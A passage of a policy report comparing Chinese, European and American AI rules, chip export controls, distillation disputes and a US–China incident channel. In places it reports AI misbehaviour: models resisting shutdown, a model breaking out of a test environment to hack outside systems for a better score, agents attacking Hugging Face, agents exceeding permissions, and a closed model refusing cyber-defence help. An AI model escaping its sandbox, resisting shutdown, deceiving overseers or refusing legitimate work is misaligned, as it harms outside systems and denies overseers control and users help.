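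A company can usually obey Chinese, American and European rules by doing the compliance work three times. The rules would fit together better if one set of tests, labels or incident reports satisfied all three.

### What a company must do in China

China's basic rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

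China requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration reviews the application and tests the model before regulators in Beijing decide, so the filing works much like a licence.

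TC260, the standards committee, set pass marks for the assessment in a 2024 technical document. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

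The company's duties continue after launch. Its chatbot must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or discriminates against people. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop and remove it, retrain the model or take similar steps, and tell the authorities. When users break the law, it must act against them, keep records and report them. This rule would cover a user who asked for help making a nerve agent, so the 2023 measures address some severe misuse, but only after someone has attempted it and only on a service the company runs.

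Since September 2025, China has required two kinds of label on AI-generated material. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Websites that distribute the material must check for the hidden label and warn their users.

Chinese rules from November 2025 require a company that has a serious cybersecurity incident to tell the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or directly costs more than 5 million yuan. Colville criticises the rules for not requiring public disclosure. They were written for failures of networks and data, so a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything probably wouldn't trigger them.

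China's newest binding rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Tutoring bots and office assistants are exempt, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, which is much harder for a service with millions of users.

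### What the Governance Framework adds

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is not legally binding. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise a company. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk.

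The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, in 2024, described loss of control as something that a future AI might cause. According to Reuters, the second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of this danger as current. It lists taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation among the inherent risks of models. Besides the reports of models that resisted shutdown, it describes a model that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked real systems outside to improve its score. This closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

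TC260 gives agents their own section for the first time and warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system to complete the task. The committee also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks. It acknowledges the weaknesses of open-weight safeguards, but also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety mechanisms.

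OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, compares the remedies for agents to managing staff. An operator should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework's supporters describe testing that combines self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a Cyberspace Administration centre, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails and checks for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. His remark suggests that the system TC260 describes doesn't fully exist yet.

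### What Europe requires of the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models as well as the products built with them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, though those that release their models under a free and open-source licence are usually exempt from this.

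That exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add smaller models because of their abilities or their reach. The provider then has to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
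- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. It names the same four dangers as DeepSeek's December policy, but the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

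A Chinese developer comes under these rules when it places a model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. Unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption, it must appoint a representative in the EU. It can try to avoid the rules by excluding Europe in its licence, as Tencent did with several of its earlier Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway can become responsible for the model itself. That would be a heavy burden for a small firm that knows little about how the model was trained.

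The Commission has less power over open weights than these provisions suggest. It could order DeepSeek to withdraw a model, and European companies could stop hosting it, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. A start-up with no European assets could also be slow to pay a fine. The threat is more serious for Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe.

### American promises and state laws

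The main US federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese company signed. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

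California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is binding and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. When they release such a model, they must publish basic information about it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crime or loss of control.

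New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same plan but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law of August 2025 instead regulates a specific use of AI, banning companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. These laws may not last in their present form, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

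For Chinese developers, the thresholds in these laws may matter more than the duties. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model underlying R1, gives 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

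6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The model that alarmed Silicon Valley in January 2025 was trained with about a third of the computation needed to reach Europe's threshold and a thirtieth of that needed to reach California's. Newer Chinese models have used more computation, but their developers still have far fewer chips than American developers. A Chinese laboratory that learned to match last year's best American model with a tenth of the computation could stay outside California's SB 53. The European Commission could still bring the model under its rules by designating it, but California would have to change its law to cover it. From 2027, a California state agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

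### One chatbot in three places

Suppose a Hangzhou start-up with annual revenue of $300 million trains a model called Willow, which can generate images as well as text. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens, so training takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The company launches a Willow chatbot in Shanghai, Brussels and California on the same day and publishes the weights.

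| | Shanghai | Brussels | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot opens | Security assessment, filing and official tests | No approval needed, but the company must test the model and reduce systemic risks | No approval and no duties under SB 53 |
| Publishing the weights | No separate test for dangerous abilities | Same duties as for the model behind the chatbot | No duties under SB 53 |
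| Political content | Must follow Party values and avoid banned subjects | No official political line | No official political line |
| Labels | Visible and hidden, including on text | Notice that users are talking to AI; machine-readable marks, including on text | Hidden marks on pictures once Willow has more than a million monthly users |
| Serious incident | Cyberspace office within four hours, if it is a serious cybersecurity incident | Commission, within two to 15 days under the code | No report under SB 53 |

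Suppose Willow is very good at helping people make a pathogen. In Shanghai the chatbot could still pass its assessment if it refused the sample questions, and the 2023 measures wouldn't stop the company from publishing the weights. In the EU the company would have to assess and reduce the danger, and the Commission could order it to withdraw Willow if it didn't. SB 53 wouldn't apply because Willow took too little computation to train.

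If the company had used five times as much computation, California would require it to publish basic information about Willow, but not to provide the safety framework or risk summaries, because its revenue would still be too low. Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the limit, would have to provide both for an identical model.

The chatbot would also have to satisfy European data protection law, under which Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025. A European company could instead run Willow's weights on its own computers. But if the company retrained Willow with more than a third of the computation originally used to train it, the company would count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's guidelines.

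### How far Chinese rules reach beyond public services and content

SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted Chinese safety disclosures, concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require frontier developers to assess risks based on what their models can do, and neither does the Governance Framework, according to The Indian Express. The Willow example supports this, particularly the lack of a check on weights. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, similarly found that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread. They want a permanent centre to do both, with stricter treatment for highly capable models, according to AI Safety in China.

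One set of rules does cover research. In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The committees review projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The measures may be one reason DeepSeek has an ethics committee. But their effect will depend on standards that CAICT and another institute have yet to write, and a committee can approve a project without measuring whether the resulting model could design a pathogen.

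The rules on AI companions do not concern political content, and the next binding rules may cover what agents do. In July, China approved work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents offered to the public. The telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报 reports in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) that the standard will provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing, and that it responds to agents that exceed their permissions, misuse tools or depart from what users intended. If the final standard tests whether an agent tries to leave its permitted environment, China will have a binding test for one form of loss of control. The standard would still not cover agents that a company uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

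A legal analysis on Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026), describes the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents as a policy document, although Reuters calls them "rules" that require developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines show where regulation is going, and companies may well follow them, but a regulator would need another law to punish a company that didn't.

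SemiAnalysis is therefore right about capability. China's rules now cover emotional dependence and will probably soon cover agents' actions, so the common shorthand that China regulates only "content" is out of date. American and European lawmakers don't measure capability very well either. They mostly use the amount of computation as a rough substitute, and V3 shows that it can be misleading.

China could close much of the gap without a new law by adding dangerous-capability tests to the security assessment that chatbots already undergo. To cover open weights, it would also need a rule that applies when a developer uploads them. Scholars from two leading legal institutes have proposed duties to prevent extreme risks in a comprehensive AI law, and a foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. But articles in state media in April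 argued that conditions weren't ripe for a single law, so an expanded assessment looks more likely in the near future.

### Test methods that could travel

The best prospect for a common standard is a shared way to test for severe risks. The risks being tested for already overlap. CAICT's updated benchmark, released in February 2026, includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the list. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

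Mutual recognition of test results is difficult. Before accepting a Chinese result, a European official would need to know who chose the questions, whether the filters were on and how many times the testers tried. The science is also unsettled. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk and building secure infrastructure for tests among its research priorities.

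As a smaller first step, institutes in different countries could test the same model under the same conditions and see whether their scores agree. Chinese open-weight models make this unusually easy. The institutes could publish their methods for cyber tests on simulated networks, but they should keep the most sensitive biology questions private. If their results differed widely, they would at least learn that mutual recognition was premature.

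### Labels and agent identities

Labels are simpler because they record where material came from, not whether its message is acceptable. China, the EU and California all require some kind of machine-readable mark on AI-generated pictures. One file format could carry the information that all three require, and a company could add a visible Chinese notice where the law requires it. The main technical weakness everywhere is that someone who runs an open model privately can switch the labels off.

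Rules on AI companions are also moving in similar directions. California requires their operators to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. Regulators could share evidence on which interventions work, even if they disagree about banning virtual partners for teenagers.

Rules for AI agents could be harder to fit together. China has published seven advisory standards for connecting agents made by different companies, and has issued more than 2,000 identity codes for tracing agents. *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news service ETNet, says an English translation of the standards is already public, Russian and Arabic versions are planned, and promotion is starting in regions such as Southeast Asia. The codes could help investigators find the operator of a runaway agent. They would help less if American agents used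 different codes, and American companies already have their own ways of connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. The 人民邮电报 article openly presents China's mandatory agent standard as a way to gain influence over international rules, which could discourage Washington from adopting it.

### What counts as an incident

A shared definition of a serious incident is realistic, but existing definitions fit the Hugging Face attack poorly. California's law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but not in a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the behaviour of July's agents showed this. China's rules would apply if the victim's losses were large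 enough. The European code is the clearest because it gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves its model.

Governments could agree on a narrower reportable event, such as an AI agent gaining access to another organisation's computers without permission. Nobody would have to decide what the agent intended or whether its developer was careless. The definition would also cover accidents that injured nobody but might have done so on a hospital's network. Each country could keep its own reporting deadline and decide whether to tell the public. The shortest deadlines would suit an emergency best, because 15 days is too long for another government to wait for information.

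### Where a common standard is unrealistic

The rules conflict most clearly over political content. A chatbot in Shanghai must uphold the Party's values, while the US Constitution would prevent California from imposing an official view of history. The US government could hardly endorse all of the Governance Framework, which includes threats to ideological security among AI's risks. OhmyNews notes that the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. TC260 also lists other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk.

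A company can filter its chatbot differently in Shanghai and Brussels, but it publishes only one set of weights unless it trains a separate version for foreigners. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore also gets the political tendencies the model learned in training. European law doesn't forbid these tendencies, and users can try to remove them with further training. In the United States, they could make the government less likely to buy the model, because a July 2025 order by Trump tells federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

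None of this prevents agreement on tests for severe risks, because a foreign regulator can accept a model's score on questions about anthrax without considering its score on questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

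## Whether competition leaves room for cooperation

The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and their companies compete for many of the same customers. This competition leaves less time for testing, gives developers reasons to hide their methods, and makes each government suspicious of the other's proposals. It also leads to restrictions, above all on chips, that the other side treats as hostile. A foreign regulator who accepted a Chinese model's score on questions about anthrax would also be relying on a rival's laboratory.

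China and the United States can still cooperate on testing and accidents, because neither would have to give up its chance of winning the AI race. A joint slowdown is much harder to agree on while Washington is also trying to keep China behind.

### Time and chips for testing

People at Chinese laboratories told Graylin in Shanghai that they were short of computing power for safety tests. Several argued that if Americans really cared about safety they would let China have more chips, because a company with few resources is more likely to cut corners. Graylin and colleagues add that engineers lose time adapting models to Huawei's chips, which people in the industry consider about two generations behind the best.

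This argument suits the people making it and is only partly convincing. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company that can train Kimi K3 has enough to test it. Graylin also found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, so they might well use extra chips to train bigger models rather than to test for safety.

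Lack of time is a better explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only about a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had spent two more months on tests, its model would have been outdated at launch. But Moonshot is also Chinese, so looser American controls wouldn't have relieved this pressure.

Local governments add to the competitive pressure. They give AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and delaying a model doesn't help them with jobs, growth or innovation.

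American companies face similar pressure. According to Thorbecke, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

### How American chip controls have changed

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced controls on advanced chips and supercomputing equipment to slow China's military modernisation. A year later it extended them to less powerful chips and more manufacturing equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the 2023 rules also expanded the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through middlemen.

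The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered chip exports to almost every country and the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it.

Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began considering applications case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. Nvidia still couldn't sell its newer and more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

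Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had recently obtained about 10,000 each, one-sixtieth of that number. Beijing is therefore partly responsible for China's chip shortage, which weakens the complaint that Washington is depriving Chinese safety teams of chips.

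On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the approved chips to China. It gave no reason.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Graylin's contacts said that training a frontier model in China still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips in other countries. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a supporting study, in which researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell hardware.

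The new rule is meant to close this route. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

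A rough calculation shows what a Chinese company could still do with 750 rented chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that:

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Under the limit, training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Training Willow, the hypothetical model that uses seven times as many operations, would take two and a half years. The limit allows a company to train a model like those of late 2024 but makes it very hard to train a competitive new one.

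The 750-chip threshold leaves plenty of room for safety tests. If one copy of Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, 750 chips could run eleven copies at once. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a company might also rent chips from several unconnected data centres, staying under the threshold at each. Those chips would be useful for testing models or answering customers, but not for training one very large model.

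Beijing objected the next day. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry said the rule contradicted what the two governments had agreed and called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

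The rule's timing and source made the dispute worse. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen three days later. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, and Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed it through. Bessent had also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models. He may see no contradiction, since a country can share safety methods with a rival and still deny it chips. But several people Graylin met in Shanghai in July had already told him that export controls and blacklists were now the main grievance against Washington, ahead of tariffs.

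Beijing remained publicly open to discussing safety. Global Times (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen meeting Xi called for more coordination with the United States to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The rule may still have made Chinese officials less willing to share technical information, but a public statement wouldn't reveal that.

China also restricts exports, and in October it introduced new controls on AI exports. According to Graylin, American sceptics had already been saying that such controls would show Beijing using a tactic it condemns in others.

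### The accusations of distillation

In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said the three companies did this to train their own models, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

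In its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers. The table gives the totals for four of them from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), with daily averages that assume steady use throughout each period.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
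|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | more than 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

DeepSeek's daily rate of use was more than three times Moonshot's, but its total is lower because it covers only two weeks.

Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used this reasoning to train three versions of Qwen. A model can learn more from another model's reasoning than from the answer alone.

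Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. These requests included material from a Chinese police case-management system, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. One came from a user who Anthropic thinks is likely in the Chinese military. If this is accurate, Beijing has its own reason to stop the practice, which put Chinese police data on an American company's servers.

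#### What the Chinese side replies

After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Global Times' request for comment. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors. He may not be neutral, since Anthropic's September report accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

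The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data.

That example supports Tian's claim that distillation is common, but it doesn't rebut the charge of using thousands of fake accounts to get round a ban. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method and says developers routinely use it on their own models.

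#### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic can count the requests that reached its servers, but outsiders can't inspect its logs and have to trust its conclusion that accounts apparently based in Singapore and Japan belonged to a company in Beijing. The US National Security Agency and other agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, which lends Anthropic's claim some support. However, the agencies aren't neutral either and may have relied partly on what American developers told them.

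The effect of the alleged copying is even harder to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. A hundred million exchanges could be decisive for one model and nearly useless for another, depending on what the developer asked and how it used the answers. The accusations are specific enough that it is reasonable to believe large-scale extraction took place, but they don't show that Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to it.

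Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety problem because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The evidence is mixed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from one of the accused companies, refused most openly malicious hacking requests, though it did worse on biology. A developer that copies a model's skills can still train its own model to refuse harmful requests.

A better safety argument against distillation is that it could shorten the time between a dangerous closed model and an open-weight one with similar abilities, which would give hospitals and software companies less time to prepare.

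The dispute also encourages secrecy. Anthropic already tries to stop users from extracting Claude's full reasoning, and Moonshot allegedly found a way around this. Hiding the reasoning protects Anthropic's investment but makes it harder for outside researchers to see why a model behaved badly. To a developer, a Chinese safety researcher who asks a model thousands of difficult questions looks much like a company trying to copy it. Joint testing would therefore need approved accounts and agreed limits on what the testers may keep.

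### The case for keeping an American lead

In September, Dario Amodei proposed slowing down frontier AI while tightening chip controls and cracking down on distillation. Chinese state media attacked the proposal, but there is a good argument for combining these policies.

Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of every Chinese one. It can spend three months testing a model and fixing the problems it finds, and still release it first. If it is only one month ahead, the same tests would let a competitor take the lead, possibly one that had tested much less, so the developer would have to choose between safety and staying ahead. Chip controls and defences against distillation stop the lead from shrinking while the developer tests its model.

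A lead also gives defenders time. When Anthropic built Mythos, software companies could start to repair the kinds of flaws it finds before anyone published an open-weight model that could find them too. Six months is enough to fix many of the most important systems, but one month may not be. Defenders get this time because closed models are easier to restrict than open ones, not because American companies are more virtuous than Chinese ones.

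The third benefit is bargaining power. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, who used to work at the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel discussion that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks on AI cooperation. A government that expects to catch up next year has little reason to accept limits now, while one that expects to fall further behind might prefer limits that also bind the leader. McGuire still considers talks useful for understanding the risks and building some confidence.

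There is evidence that the controls work. People in the Chinese industry say Huawei's chips are two generations behind, and according to projections in the US Congress, China won't make its own equivalent of the H200 until 2028. Even Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, said the performance gap between the two countries' best models "could persist for quite some time", according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

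A lead over China doesn't protect a company from its American competitors. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and neither is seven months behind. If Anthropic paused development for three months, it would probably lose its place to one of them long before Moonshot caught up. The lead gives American developers time for safety only if they agree to use it that way or the government makes them.

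So far, Trump and other American politicians have mostly treated the US lead in AI as something to protect. If that policy continues, the lead will still help defenders, but it won't give the companies more time to test.

The argument about bargaining power has a similar weakness, because a country that is far ahead can offer a better deal but has less reason to offer one. The case for a lead is therefore strongest when Americans also commit to using some of it for safety, as in a package like Amodei's, since chip controls without that commitment are mainly a way to win the competition.

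### What the controls cost

Graylin accepts that the controls hurt Chinese developers and that nobody has fully got around them at the frontier. But he argues that China has now organised itself to cope, so tightening them further achieves less and damages trust more. The Chinese contacts he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

He wrote this before the November rule and may have underestimated how much further Washington could tighten its restrictions. He had described renting foreign chips as the main way Chinese developers trained frontier models, and Washington has now targeted that practice. His point about trust has held up better, because the rule gave Beijing a new reason to say that Washington had departed from what the two leaders agreed.

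The controls also push China towards its own chips. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 chips to compensate for each chip's weakness. Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expected Moonshot and Alibaba to move work to such systems gradually, starting with running finished models. He thought they would move their most important training only if the system proved reliable or Nvidia's supply became too risky. The events of November have made that supply much riskier.

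Relaxing the controls now probably wouldn't reverse this shift. In 2018, after American sanctions nearly ruined the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that China couldn't buy or beg for core technologies. Beijing's limits on the H200 show that it will accept some shortage today to build up its own industry. As China makes more of its own chips, Washington can restrict less, and any future agreement on computing power would depend more on Chinese cooperation with inspectors.

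Competition does the most harm to proposals for a slowdown. If Chinese developers stopped while they were six or seven months behind and still cut off from the best chips, they would be agreeing to stay behind. They couldn't know whether the Americans would share the benefits of the pause or use the time to build more data centres. Such an offer looks like a trap even if the people proposing it are sincere.

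Washington could make such an offer more credible without giving up its chip controls. Graylin suggests that it remove a few companies from its trade blacklists as a trial, on certain conditions. His contacts asked for this more often than anything else, and it would be easy to reverse. Sceptics reply that it would give Chinese companies real capability in exchange for goodwill. That is a fair objection to unconditional removal, but it would be much weaker if each company first had to publish dangerous-capability tests that outsiders could repeat.

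### Whether safety can win customers

Competition could also encourage safety, if customers cared enough about it. Chinese developers depend increasingly on foreign buyers, many of whom are wary of sending them data or trusting their agents. Thorbecke calls safety a new front in the AI race and cites the recent steps by Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. She also gives domestic reasons, including plans for a law that would cover the full life cycle of AI.

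Competition on safety works best when an unsafe model would harm the buyer. A bank, for example, will pay for an agent that criminals can't hijack, and it wants to know which company is reading its requests. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward customers' requests to Claude, foreign businesses have reason to demand an independent audit, and an honest competitor could gain from offering one.

Customers have little reason to pay extra for a safer model when the harm would fall on someone else. A bank, for example, gets no direct benefit from a model that can't help design a pathogen.

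Safeguards can drive customers away. According to Graylin and colleagues, a closed American model refused requests for help with cyber defence during the response to the Hugging Face attack in July, and the defenders used GLM-5.2 instead. They had good reason to want a model that would work with attack code, but a developer could easily conclude from the episode that a model with fewer restrictions sells better. Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro went against this incentive, which makes it more impressive than another safety report would have been.

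Governments and large customers could change developers' incentives by refusing to buy any frontier model without published test results for severe risks. They would have to agree on the tests first, because otherwise each developer would choose tests on which its own model did well. Common tests would let Chinese and American companies compete on safety in a way buyers could understand.

### The 1972 agreement between rival navies

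At a session in Shanghai on cooperation over advanced AI, speakers argued that countries don't need the same laws if they can agree on ways to connect their different systems. Graylin considers this the clearest practical proposal of the conference and cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent.

American and Soviet warships had often sailed dangerously close to one another, and some had collided. Under the agreement, each navy promised to keep its ships clear of the other's formations, stop simulating attacks on the other's ships, and use agreed signals. Neither side gave up any ships. Graylin thinks the precedent matters because the two governments expected to remain adversaries.

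For AI, he envisages a common list of incident types, a shared reporting form, agreed levels of urgency and tests that both countries accept. These measures would be compatible with McGuire's claims about the value of a lead. The United States could keep its chip controls and China could keep trying to catch up, just as both navies kept building ships.

The comparison is less helpful for accidents inside a laboratory. A naval captain who broke the rules usually did so in full view of the other side, and his own government could punish him. Private companies run most AI agents, and a foreign government may never hear about one that deceives its developers during training. The 1972 agreement is the best guide for incidents in which an agent breaks into a computer in the other country, because the victim has a chance of noticing, as a ship's crew would notice a near collision.

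## What the US–China dialogue and incident channel can do

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. It could give them some of the benefits that the American and Soviet navies gained from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. By 4 December, neither government had publicly explained what counts as an incident or who would answer the line. If they settle those points, the line could help each government tell an accident from an attack.

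### Official talks before September 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly and led to no joint statement. That November, Xi and then US president Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise was easy to make, and neither country gained a way to check that the other kept it.

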